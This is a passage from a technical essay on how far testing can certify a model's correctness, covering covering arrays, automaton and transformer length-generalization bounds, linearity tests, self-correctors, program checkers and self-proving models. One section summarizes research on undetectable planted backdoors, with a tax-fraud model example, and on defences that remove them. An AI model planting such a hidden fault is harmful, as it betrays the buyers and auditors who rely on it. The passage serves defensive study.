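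If the failure indicator depends on only $k$ of the 40 bits, some setting of those bits must cause failure, and at least a share $2^{-k}$ of all inputs have that setting. For $k=10$, about 14,000 fresh tests are enough, even if nobody knows which ten bits matter. A million fresh tests are enough for $k=16$. By the counting argument above, there is also a fixed list of about 28,000 tests that covers every choice of ten bits. (Software testers use lists of this kind, called covering arrays, when they suspect that bugs come from combinations of a few settings.)

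For the same reason, a bound on circuit size helps only if it is very small. A circuit with $g$ two-input gates can depend on at most $g+1$ input bits. If the failure indicator has at most 15 such gates, it depends on at most 16 bits, and a million fresh tests are enough. But 39 AND gates and at most 40 NOT gates can recognize any single input. Once the class allows 79 gates, a model may fail on any one pair and no others, so the only hitting set is the complete list of inputs.

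The table shows how many tests each assumption requires for the adder. The fresh tests are uniformly random and miss a wrong model with probability at most about one in a million, while the fixed tests never miss one.

| Assumption | Fresh tests | Fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model is a polynomial of degree at most 1,024 | 2 | 525,825 |
| Failure indicator is a parity function | 20 | 40 |
| Failure depends on 10 unknown bits | 14,000 | at most 28,000 |
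| Failures come in runs of at least 274,877 | 55 million | 4,000,013 |
| Model adds column by column with at most 10 states | at most 58 million | 458,752 |
| Failure implies failure on every larger input | 15 trillion | 1 |
| Failure indicator has at most 79 gates | 15 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

Neither kind of testing always takes fewer tests. For the polynomials, two random sums are nearly conclusive, while certainty takes half a million. In the second-to-last row, random tests are practically useless, but one well-chosen test is conclusive.

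### Machines with few states

A *finite automaton* is a finite-state machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, then accepts or rejects it. If two automata with $p$ and $q$ states don't accept exactly the same strings, then one accepts and the other rejects some string of at most $p+q-2$ symbols. To see this, we can group the $p+q$ states so that two states are in the same group if starting from either gives the same result on every string of at most $k$ symbols. At $k=0$ there are two groups, the accepting states and the rest. Each increase in $k$ splits at least one group, until an increase splits none, and then no later increase does either. There can't be more than $p+q$ groups, so the splitting ends by $k=p+q-2$.

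A machine with two states, "carry" and "no carry", can do schoolbook addition in binary. It reads one column of digits at a time, starting at the right, and writes one digit of the sum for each. For machines that write an output at every step, the bound is one symbol longer, $p+q-1$. So if the model is known to be such a machine with at most ten states, and it ever adds incorrectly, it must make a mistake in the first $2+10-1=11$ columns of some sum. If it passes a test on all pairs of 11-bit numbers, about 4.2 million sums, then it adds numbers of any length correctly.

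Chow, whose restriction to finite-state machines came up earlier, gave a more economical method, now called the W-method. (M. P. Vasilevskii had published a similar one in 1973.) Suppose first that the model has at most two states. Seven sums are enough:

0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3.

A column of two 0s must give 0 at the start but 1 after a column of two 1s. A model that gets both right is in a different state each time, so the evaluator has seen both of its states. The seven sums try all four possible columns in each state and follow each with a column of two 0s, whose output shows which state the model has moved to, so together they determine the machine completely.

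If the model may have more states than the correct machine, the evaluator has to search for the extra ones. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, a 2021 paper, gives the key step in general form. If the tests have already told $n$ states apart and the implementation has at most $m$, every other state can be reached from a known one with at most $m-n$ further inputs. The evaluator therefore tries every sequence of that length. For the adder with $e$ extra states, this takes $7\cdot4^e$ sums. That is 458,752 sums for ten states in total, all of numbers below 1,024, and 120 billion for 19 states, about a ninth of all inputs.

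*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) calls the extra sequences unavoidable. The extra states could work like a combination lock that opens only after one particular sequence of columns, and an evaluator who skips that sequence will never see the fault. No finite set of tests is therefore complete for machines of every size. In practice, testers assume that the real machine has at most $k$ more states than the hypothesis (*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, 2024).

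One way to relax this assumption is to limit how many inputs it takes to reach the extra states, instead of how many extra states there are. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) considers machines in which every state can be reached by a sequence from a known set $A$ followed by at most $k$ further inputs. Several standard methods, including the W-method, already produce conclusive tests for this class. The H-method can fail to do so, although its tests are conclusive for machines with a bounded number of states.

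A hardware maker can bound the number of states by counting memory cells, since $b$ bits of memory allow at most $2^b$ states, and ten states fit in four bits. A language model stores far more than four bits about the text it has read so far, so a bound based on its memory would be too large to be useful for the W-method.

### Finite test lengths for transformers

Researchers studying *length generalization* have recently looked for similar bounds for transformers. A model generalizes in length if it learns a task from short inputs and also performs it on longer ones. An evaluator can use the same results to find out how long test inputs have to be.

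In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) define the *length complexity* of a class as the smallest $N$ such that any two different functions in it disagree on some input of length at most $N$. If the model and the correct function both belong to the class, the inputs up to length $N$ form a hitting set. For programs of a given size, such an $N$ always exists because there are only finitely many of them, but there may be no way to calculate it.

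Chen and colleagues show that an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length exactly when an algorithm can decide, for any two programs in the class, whether they are equivalent. If we can calculate a sufficient length, we can decide equivalence by comparing the two programs on every input up to that length. No algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets, so no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for them.

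Their other results concern C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Theorists use it as a model of what transformers can compute. For one-layer programs with whole-number parameters of at most $T$, inputs of length on the order of $T^2$ are enough. For a restricted kind of two-layer program with $K$ counting units in its first layer, the required length is at most $T^{O(K)}$.

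With a sufficient length of 100, testing every string is impractical, because there are more than $10^{30}$ strings of 0s and 1s of that length. But a one-layer program's answer depends only on the string's length and its number of 1s, so testing one string for each combination is enough. That comes to about 5,000 strings up to length 100.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, even with two layers. The proof turns equations in whole numbers into programs. The program for $x\cdot y=z$, for example, accepts certain strings made of equal-sized blocks, in which the number of $z$s is the number of $x$s times the number of $y$s. Such programs can be combined into one that accepts at least one string if and only if a given system of equations has a solution.

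If the correct behaviour is to reject every string, this program is perfect exactly when the equations have no solution. Otherwise, its shortest failure is at least as long as the shortest written solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have a solution. So no algorithm can compute, from the program's size alone, how long the tests have to be.

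The same is true of two-layer transformers that round numbers outside attention (the operation that combines information from earlier positions) but not inside it. If the transformer also rounds to a fixed precision inside attention, a length exponential in a polynomial of its precision, width and depth is sufficient. Yang and colleagues prove that exponential length is sometimes necessary. A one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least $2^p$ copies of the letter $a$, so it behaves identically to a model that rejects everything on every string shorter than $2^p$.

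| Class | Input length that suffices |
|---|---|
| Automata with at most $c$ states | $2c-2$ |
| Context-free grammars | no computable bound |
| One-layer C-RASP, parameters up to $T$ | order $T^2$ |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | $T^{O(K)}$ |
| General C-RASP, two layers or more | no computable bound |
| Transformers with fixed precision throughout | exponential in a polynomial of precision, width and depth |

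*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit length $C$ for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, the signals that mark each symbol's position in the text. Two such transformers that agree on every string up to length $C$ agree on all strings. The proof combines the two into one automaton that detects disagreements. A transformer never removes anything from its stored record of earlier symbols, so this automaton can't return to a state after leaving it. Each route through the automaton therefore has length at most $C$, so if it can reach a disagreement, it can do so within $C$ symbols.

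Henry and colleagues also prove a version for random tests. If the model is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of uniformly random strings of length up to $K$, and $K$ is large enough, then its error rate on longer random strings stays below $3\varepsilon$, however long they are. With an alphabet of four symbols, $C=100$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to three in a million, $K$ must be about 660 by their formula. By the rule of three, a million fresh tests with no errors would then give 95% confidence that the error rate up to length $K$ is below three in a million, and therefore below nine in a million at every greater length.

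This may be the easiest of the assumptions so far to check for a trained transformer. The developer knows the number of layers, the width and the number format, and the result about $C$ holds for any weights. The difficulty is the size of $C$. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet give realistic numbers for specific models, because the constants depend heavily on the number format. Language models also use positional encodings. The paper uses local attention, which is limited to recent symbols, as a simplified substitute, and this increases the bound further.

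The result also requires that some transformer in the class give the correct answers, and for column-by-column addition none does. A transformer in this class can't return to a state after leaving it, so if it reads a long enough alternation of columns with two 1s and columns with two 0s, it must eventually stay in one state for both kinds of column. From then on it gives the same output for every column of two 0s. But the correct output is 1 if the previous column had two 1s and 0 if it had two 0s, so every transformer in the class gets some long sum wrong. This doesn't rule out one that adds 20-bit numbers correctly, or a larger model that adds by some other method.

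*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of strings to test instead of their length. There are doubly exponentially many strings of exponential length, but most of them are unnecessary. For one-layer C-RASP and for the fragment that corresponds to fixed-precision transformers, any two programs that differ on some string also differ on one with a short description, such as "$a$ repeated a million times, then $b$". There are only exponentially many such descriptions, so an evaluator could test just the strings they describe.

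The number of tests then depends on how long a program the task requires. Checking whether a string has more than $k$ copies of $a$ takes a program of about $\log k$ symbols, so the number of test strings grows polynomially in $k$. Checking whether the number of $a$s is even, up to a limit proportional to $k$, takes a program whose length grows like $k$, so the bound on the number of test strings becomes exponential. In Zetzsche and colleagues' experiments, trained transformers generalized almost perfectly on the first task and failed on the second at moderate $k$. These results fit the theory, though an upper bound can't prove that a task is hard.

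Other guarantees are about what a model will learn rather than what a test can show. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the C-RASP guarantees assume an idealized learner, which chooses among the transformers that fit the training data perfectly and favours simple ones. To rely on these guarantees, an evaluator would need a reason to think actual training does the same.

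The evidence that transformers generalize to longer inputs is mixed. Yang and colleagues describe transformers that generalized from inputs of length 50 to length 150, or from 40 to 500, but performance always deteriorated eventually as inputs got longer. They also cite 2021 experiments on addition, in which models with up to three billion parameters trained on 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit ones, though training on 30 digits did carry over to 60. An evaluator who tested the 15-digit models only on short sums would have been badly wrong about their ability to add longer numbers.

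### Test hypotheses in software engineering

*Software testing based on formal specifications* (Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, 1991) makes these assumptions explicit. It describes a *testing context* with three parts: hypotheses about the program, a set of tests, and an oracle that judges the results. The context is practicable if the set of tests is finite, the oracle can judge all of them, no correct program fails, and every incorrect program that satisfies the hypotheses fails at least one test. The last condition means that the tests form a hitting set for the faults that the hypotheses allow, so stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets.

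In *Testing can be formal, too*, Gaudel starts from an exhaustive set of tests and treats every reduction of that set as an additional hypothesis about the program. On this view, an evaluator who runs a million tests and declares the adder perfect has made a very strong assumption, whether or not they wrote it down.

A *uniformity hypothesis* divides the inputs into groups and assumes that a program that is right on one member of a group is right on all of them. A natural way to group the adder's inputs is by which columns produce a carry. Each of the 20 columns can carry or not, so there are $2^{20}$ groups. If the hypothesis holds, correct answers to 1,048,576 sums, one from each group, show that the adder is right on every input. That is only slightly more than the million random sums in the original example, though random sums would miss many groups.

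This hypothesis is somewhat plausible for a circuit that adds column by column, because columns affect each other through carries. It fails for the adder with the extra line of code, because the sums it gets wrong have the same carry patterns as sums it gets right. We cannot tell from outside which inputs a trained model processes in the same way.

A *regularity hypothesis* is the assumption that if a program is right on all inputs up to a certain size, it is right on all larger ones. The length bounds for automata and transformers prove that this assumption holds for particular classes.

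*Mutation testing*, in which testers make small changes to a program and check whether their tests detect them, relies on two further assumptions. *A New Perspective on the Competent Programmer Hypothesis* (2025) describes the *competent programmer hypothesis* as the assumption that most programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct. The *coupling effect* is that tests that detect all simple faults will probably detect most complex ones.

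Suppose a column-by-column adder has at most one faulty column, which may respond to its two digits and incoming carry in any wrong way. Eight sums are enough to find it: 0 + 0, 0 + 1,048,575, 1,048,575 + 0, 1,048,575 + 1,048,575, 1 + 1,048,575, 1,048,575 + 1, 349,525 + 349,525 and 699,050 + 699,050. Together they test every column on every combination of digits and carry it can receive. A wrong digit appears directly in the sum, and a wrong carry makes the next digit wrong.

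These tests can miss a pair of faults. Suppose one column, somewhere above the lowest, passes on the wrong carry whenever its digits are 0 and 1, in that order, and the next column misreads its incoming carry whenever its own digits are 0 and 1 in the same order. In each of the eight sums, either both columns have these digits or neither does, so the faults cancel whenever they occur. But on random inputs, exactly one of the two columns has these digits 37.5% of the time, and the sum is then wrong. A handful of random sums would almost certainly catch the pair. This example supports the coupling effect, but only because the second fault occurs as often as the first.

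Even under the competent programmer hypothesis, tests can miss errors. The line that makes the adder fail on 274,877 inputs is a small change to correct code, yet a million random tests usually miss it. The changes that testers try also have to resemble real mistakes. Researchers at the University of Passau tried to recreate real faults through chains of small changes. *Current mutation operators not enough to reproduce real world bugs* reports that the hypothesis seemed to hold, but the usual kinds of change were inadequate.

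The hypothesis is also unclear for a trained model, which has no source code for its method of adding. If "nearly correct" means a low error rate, fresh tests can confirm it, but a low error rate also makes the remaining errors easy to miss. If it means that the model's internal method is a small change away from a correct one, someone would first have to identify that method.

Gaudel (2017) accepts in lecture slides that there is no sensible way to test a system that could be "any demonic system". She suggests checking the necessary assumptions by other means, such as static checks of the program, preliminary tests and prior knowledge of its environment. A static check of ordinary software's code can confirm, for instance, that no branch depends on the number 700,000. A black-box evaluator of a trained model can't run such a check, and even someone with access to the weights would have to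 work out which of them act as a branch.

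## Tasks whose answers check or correct one another

The right answers to addition problems constrain one another. Since 3 + 4 is 7 and 10 + 20 is 30, 13 + 24 has to be 37. These constraints follow from the rules of addition, so an evaluator can use them without assuming anything about how the model works or how it goes wrong.

To keep the relations simple, all sums and differences below wrap round at $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, so that 1,048,575 + 1 is 0. Wrapping loses no information. If the wrapped value of $a+b$ is smaller than $a$, the full sum is that value plus $2^{20}$, and otherwise the two are equal.

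### The linearity test

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) used relations like this to test programs. To apply the paper's best-known test, usually called the BLR test, to the adder, the evaluator draws two random pairs, $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, and queries the model on both of them and on $(a+c,\,b+d)$. The model fails if the first two answers don't add up to the third. A function that never fails is *linear*.

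The evaluator doesn't need to know any correct sums for this test. In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues describe the problem in terms of $\mathrm{Err}(f)$, the probability that a random test fails, and $\mathrm{Dist}(f)$, the share of inputs on which $f$ differs from the nearest linear function. Each of the test's three queries is uniformly random, so $\mathrm{Err}(f)\le 3\,\mathrm{Dist}(f)$, and a function close to linear rarely fails. To draw a conclusion from passing, the evaluator needs the converse, that a function that rarely fails is close to linear.

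To prove it, write $x$ for a pair and let $g(x)$ be the most common value of $f(x+y)-f(y)$ over all $y$. If $f(x)$ differs from $g(x)$, then at least half of all choices of $y$ make the test fail at $x$. The share of inputs where $f$ and $g$ differ is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{Err}(f)$. I leave out the harder step, which is to prove that $g$ is linear whenever $\mathrm{Err}(f)$ is below 2/9.

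The conclusion can be false above that rate. In arithmetic that wraps around at a large multiple of 3, a function that rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 3 fails the test exactly 2/9 of the time, yet it differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs.

If the adder passes a million random tests, then by the rule of three, $\mathrm{Err}(f)$ is below three in a million with 95% confidence. In that case, the adder differs from some linear function on at most six in a million inputs.

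For functions that take a string of bits to a single bit, the bound is even better and the whole proof is short. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Lecture 16*, shows that the linear functions here are exactly the parities, and that no test can use fewer than three queries. Write $F(x)=(-1)^{f(x)}$, write each parity $\chi$ in the same $\pm1$ form, and let $c_\chi$ be the average of $F(x)\chi(x)$ over all inputs. If $f$ differs from $\chi$ on a share $p$ of inputs, then $c_\chi=1-2p$. The squares of these correlations add up to 1. The product $F(x)F(y)F(x+y)$ is 1 when the test passes and $-1$ when it fails, so its average is $1-2\,\mathrm{Err}(f)$. Writing $F$ as a weighted sum of parities gives

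$$1-2\,\mathrm{Err}(f)=\sum_\chi c_\chi^3\ \le\ \max_\chi c_\chi\cdot\sum_\chi c_\chi^2\ =\ 1-2\,\mathrm{Dist}(f).$$

So $\mathrm{Err}(f)$ is at least $\mathrm{Dist}(f)$.

The linearity test is no better than ordinary testing at finding rare errors, and its only advantage is that nobody has to know the correct answers. The adder with 274,877 hidden errors fails about 7.5 tests in 10 million, so a million tests catch it about 53% of the time. Those tests use three million queries, and checking three million random sums against known answers would work equally well.

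### Consistent but wrong

A model that subtracts instead of adding passes every linearity test, and so does one that always returns 0. The linear functions on pairs are exactly the $2^{40}$ functions of the form $ua+vb$ for fixed $u$ and $v$. A model that computes the wrong parity also gives completely consistent answers, but it is wrong on half of all inputs.

The evaluator therefore needs some correct answers too. For the adder, two labelled examples are not enough if the model's maker knows which two they are. Suppose they are 1 + 0 = 1, which gives $u=1$, and 0 + 1 = 1, which gives $v=1$. The maker can build a model that returns 1 for both and subtracts everywhere else. This model passes nearly every linearity test but is wrong on almost every input.

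Talwar uses a counterexample of this kind to show that a model can pass two natural checks and still have a large error rate. The checks are that the model agrees with the correct function on every labelled example and that it is extremely close to some function in the right class.

His Theorem 10 gives the number of labelled examples an evaluator needs. The evaluator has labelled examples that the learner has also seen. They can also query the model on any number of new inputs, but don't know the right answers to those. If more than one candidate for the correct function fits the labelled examples, the evaluator's error cannot shrink to zero, however many extra queries they make.

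For parities of 40 bits, 39 independent labelled examples leave exactly two candidates. The learner picks one at random and builds a model that computes it. The model behaves the same whichever candidate is correct, so further queries to the model don't help the evaluator tell which one is. The model's error rate is either 0 or 1/2, with equal probability, so any estimate is off by at least 1/4 on average. One more independent labelled example shows which candidate is correct. In general, parities of $d$ bits require on the order of $d$ labelled examples.

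### Self-correction

An evaluator can expose the model that subtracts except on two memorized sums by testing 0 + 1 indirectly. For random $r$ and $s$, the evaluator queries $(r,\,1+s)$ and $(r,s)$ and subtracts the second answer from the first. The result is 1 for a correct adder but almost always −1 for this model, because neither query is likely to be one of the memorized sums.

The same trick can repair a model that is mostly right. To compute $a+b$, a *self-corrector* draws random 20-bit numbers $r$ and $s$ and takes

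$$f(a+r,\ b+s)-f(r,s).$$

For 700,000 + 250,000, suppose $r$ is 500,000 and $s$ is 900,000. After wrapping, the queries are (151,424, 101,424) and (500,000, 900,000), and the correct answers are 252,848 and 351,424. Subtracting the second answer from the first and wrapping gives 950,000, the correct sum. The model with the hidden interval gets this sum wrong when asked for it directly, but it answers both random queries correctly.

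Each query on its own is a uniformly random pair, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. If the model's error rate is 2.5 in 10 million, each query gets a wrong answer with that probability, and the difference is wrong with probability at most 5 in 10 million. This bound holds for every input, including the 274,877 on which the model always fails.

Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking a majority vote makes errors much rarer still. If a million fresh tests find no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that each vote's chance of being wrong is at most six in a million. A majority of three votes is then wrong at most about once in nine billion uses, and a majority of five at most about twice in a quadrillion.

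The model may still have more than three million failures. But the evaluator can vouch for a different system, which queries the model ten times for each sum and is almost certain to be right on any input. A claim about the model's performance on the average input therefore supports a claim about the new system's performance on every input. Theorem 3.10 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the number of errors in the model itself.

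The café's adder gets most of the till's sums wrong, but with self-correction, each vote at the till is wrong at most once in six million. This is because the model receives only random pairs, whatever the café's prices are, and it rarely fails on those.

The argument assumes that the model's answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries. A model that stored $(r,s)$ could compute $a$ and $b$ from the next query and use them to choose a wrong answer.

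There is also something circular about self-correcting an adder. The procedure itself has to compute $a+r$ and $b+s$ and then subtract, and anyone who can do that reliably doesn't need the model. Self-correction is useful when the steps around the model are simpler than the task. Dijkstra's multiplier is a better example. To multiply $x$ by $y$, we can split each into two random parts and use

$$xy=(x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)=x_1y_1+x_1y_2+x_2y_1+x_2y_2.$$

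For each vote, the multiplier multiplies four uniformly random pairs, and the rest is addition and bookkeeping for the wrapping. If the multiplier's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the vote is wrong with probability at most $4\varepsilon$.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids the circularity differently, by having the program $P$ do the extra arithmetic. Its corrector draws one random number $u$ and computes $(x+u)+(y-u)$ with three calls to $P$. If $P$ is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs, all three calls are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over repeated runs works. This method depends on the errors being scattered. If $P$ fails whenever its first number is 700,000, its error rate is only about one in a million, but the first call for 700,000 + 250,000 is always wrong. The corrector with two random numbers does not have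 this problem.

### Evaluating a model on old labels

Talwar's Theorem 11 uses self-correctors to get around his negative result about tests that the learner has already seen. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the class of functions that the correct one might belong to, such as the parities. The theorem needs a self-corrector that turns any model $f$ into a function $g$ with these properties:

- $g$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$.
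- $g$ differs from $f$ on at most $\kappa$ times as large a share of inputs as the closest function in $\mathcal{C}$ does.
- Computing $g$ at one input takes a small number of queries to $f$, each distributed like an ordinary input from $D$.

The evaluator computes $g$ on the old labelled examples and measures how often it is wrong there. They then draw fresh inputs, for which they need no answers, and measure how often $f$ and $g$ differ. The estimate $\hat{s}$ of the model's error rate is the sum of the two, plus a small allowance for sampling error. With high probability,

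$$s(f)\ \le\ \hat{s}\ \le\ s(f)+O\big(\alpha+\kappa\,d(f,\mathcal{C})\big),$$

where $s(f)$ is the true error rate, $\alpha$ is the chosen accuracy and $d(f,\mathcal{C})$ is the distance from $f$ to the closest function in $\mathcal{C}$.

Old labels are safe to use here. A model can memorize any number of examples, but the learner can't tailor $g$ to them because $g$ must belong to $\mathcal{C}$. The learner needs about $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})/\alpha^2$ labelled examples, up to logarithms. The *VC dimension* $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})$ is the largest number of inputs on which functions in $\mathcal{C}$ can produce every possible pattern of answers. With many more examples than $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})$, no function in the class can do much better on the examples than it does in general.

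Suppose a model has memorized the labelled examples and computes a wrong parity everywhere else. The self-corrector recovers that parity, which is wrong on about half of the labelled examples, so the evaluator correctly reports an error rate of about 50%.

The upper bound is loose for a model that is far from every function in $\mathcal{C}$. But the correct function is in $\mathcal{C}$, so $d(f,\mathcal{C})$ is at most the error rate, and the estimate is also small for a model with a low error rate.

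Talwar shows that, for parities of $d$ bits, about $d/\alpha^2$ labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones are enough to evaluate someone else's model, up to logarithms. The bits must be independent, and each must be 1 with probability between 1/10 and 9/10. The result holds even if a share $\alpha$ of the labels is wrong. Evaluation remains computationally easy with such noisy labels, although computer scientists believe that learning a parity from them is computationally hard.

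The other corollary covers *$k$-juntas*, functions that depend on only $k$ of the $d$ bits. It assumes that no input is more than twice as likely as under the uniform distribution. The number of labelled examples needed is about $(2^k+k\log d)/\alpha^2$, again up to logarithmic factors. A $k$-junta is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the bits, with addition modulo 2. Its value at any input is the sum of its values at $2^{k+1}-1$ related inputs, each of them random, so for $k=3$ the self-corrector needs 15 queries per vote.

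With 40-bit parities and $\alpha=0.05$, the formula gives 16,000 labelled examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while a few hundred fresh labelled tests would work as well. The method is for evaluators who can't get fresh labels. Talwar argues that somebody with enough labels to learn the task may still want to evaluate a model for it, because training may be expensive or computationally hard, and because people often want to use one general model for many tasks and measure it in several ways.

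### Removing planted faults without finding them

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can sometimes plant a fault, called a *backdoor*, in a model so that no efficient test can tell the model from a clean one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* is about removing backdoors without having to detect them. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

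In one example, a tax office buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its maker can get any return approved by making a small, secret change to the way the address is written. Testing on random returns would not reveal this.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat planting a backdoor as maliciously choosing one of the models with a low average error. A defence is secure if its output is essentially the same whichever of those models the attacker picks. The defence needs the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with random samples, and it needs the correct answers to have a suitable structure. Only the second condition is a security assumption, and it concerns the task, which the attacker doesn't control.

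One of their defences is for functions that consist of a few parities with large weights. Any model close to such a function must be noticeably correlated with each of those parities, so an attacker can't hide them. The defender finds the parities with a known algorithm that queries the model, then estimates their weights from clean labelled data, so the attacker has no influence on the resulting model.

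Another method is for tasks whose answer is a linear function of $n$ real numbers. The defender draws two points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. They query the model at both points, extrapolate linearly from the two answers to estimate the answer at the input of interest, and take the median estimate over several repetitions. Subtracting a random point from the input doesn't work here, because the difference may not look like an ordinary input and may even lie outside the permitted range.

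The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes on the order of $n$ examples. But small errors grow when the line is extended. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ on every input, the model's error must be at most $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, which is $\delta/2{,}000$ when there are 100 input numbers.

*Randomized smoothing*, a common defence against small malicious changes to an input, also queries a model at several random points and combines the answers. But these points are all close to the original input, so an attacker who has corrupted the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood still controls the result. The self-corrector spreads its queries over all inputs, and the model answers most of those correctly.

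Nobody has shown that tax fraud has the structure these defences need. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work for real models.

### Checking one answer at a time

Users of Dijkstra's multiplier will need only a few of its products, so they would lose little if they could check each one when they needed it instead of certifying them all in advance.

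Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced *program checkers* in 1989. A checker takes one input and a program's answer to it, and may query the program on other inputs. It accepts the answer if the program is correct on every input, and very probably rejects it if that answer is wrong.

Their standard example is deciding whether two networks $G$ and $H$ are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose the program answers that they are different. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its names, and asks the program whether the result is the same as $G$. If $G$ and $H$ really are different, a correct program always gives the answer that matches the checker's choice. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no trace of which one the checker picked, and the program's answer matches only half the time. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of accepting a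 wrong answer to one in a million. (If the program answers that the networks are the same, the checker uses further queries to find a matching of the names, which is easy to verify.)

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to prove that their answers are correct. They use an *interactive proof*, an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier must be *sound*, meaning that no prover can make it accept a wrong answer to any input with probability greater than some small $s$. A model is *β-self-proving* if, on inputs from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier that its answer is correct with probability at least $\beta$. Such a model is right with probability at least $\beta-s$ on inputs from that distribution.

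The model's rate of failing to prove answers is an average over inputs, but soundness applies to every input. A user with an accepted proof can therefore trust that answer without knowing the model's test scores.

Amit and colleagues tried this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3, because $-1\times48+3\times18=6$. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers, and it never accepts a wrong answer.

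| Training of a small transformer | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the last row is wrong slightly more often than the one in the first, but it is probably more useful because its user knows which 96% of answers to rely on. About two thirds of the other 4% are right but unproved. The main limitation, which Amit and colleagues acknowledge, is that each task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model.

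### When the model's owner helps

A prover can also help evaluate a whole model. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider a model owner who claims a certain error rate and an auditor who wants to reject the claim if the true rate differs from it by more than $g$. Without a prover's help, the auditor needs on the order of $1/g^2$ tests and has to judge the model's output on each one.

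In the simplest protocol, the auditor draws the $1/g^2$ fresh inputs and sends them to the owner, who judges all the outputs and returns the results. The auditor checks that the average matches the claim and then judges a random sample of about $1/g$ outputs. If the claim is off by $g$, the owner must falsify about a fraction $g$ of the results to make the average fit, and the sample will probably include a falsified one. For $g=0.01$, the auditor judges hundreds of outputs instead of tens of thousands, which saves a lot of time if each judgement takes an expert an hour.

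The auditor still has to collect all the inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the inputs come from the real world and the error rate isn't close to 0 or 1. If a public algorithm generates the inputs from random seeds, the auditor can reconstruct only the ones to be checked, and both numbers fall to about $1/g$.

The two sides may also disagree honestly about whether an output is acceptable. If they disagree completely on 1% of outputs and agree on the rest, the protocol can still detect false claims, but only those off by more than two percentage points.

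None of this makes the adder easier to certify. About $1/g$ fresh tests are enough to distinguish a perfect model from one with error rate $g$, and Couteau and colleagues show that an auditor needs at least on the order of $1/g$ evaluations even with the owner's help.

Goldwasser and others proposed *PAC verification* in 2021 to check a different claim, that a model is nearly as good as the best one in some class. The prover has plenty of data and the verifier has little. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) proves that for any class of VC dimension $d$, the verifier needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ samples, compared with order $d$ for learning a good model without help.

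For functions that are 1 on up to $d$ intervals of a line and 0 elsewhere, on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ samples are also enough. The prover sends a summary of how the data are distributed over many small segments, and the verifier checks the summary against their own samples. Checking a proposed distribution takes far fewer samples than estimating one. With 10,000 intervals, the verifier needs on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring factors that depend on accuracy.

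### Tasks without known relations

All these methods rely on either an algebraic relation between answers or a reliable way to check them. Arithmetic has both, and so do many problems in algebra. A computer can check a mathematical argument written in a formal language such as Lean, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

Most tasks people give language models don't have answers that check or correct one another. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that PAC verification and self-proving models both depend on hand-designed verifiers, and explores training verifiers instead. But according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model acting as verifier may reject good arguments or accept flawed ones when a question is near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore claims only that its procedure separates reliable from unreliable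 answers in experiments. Human checkers also make mistakes, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses the verification for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

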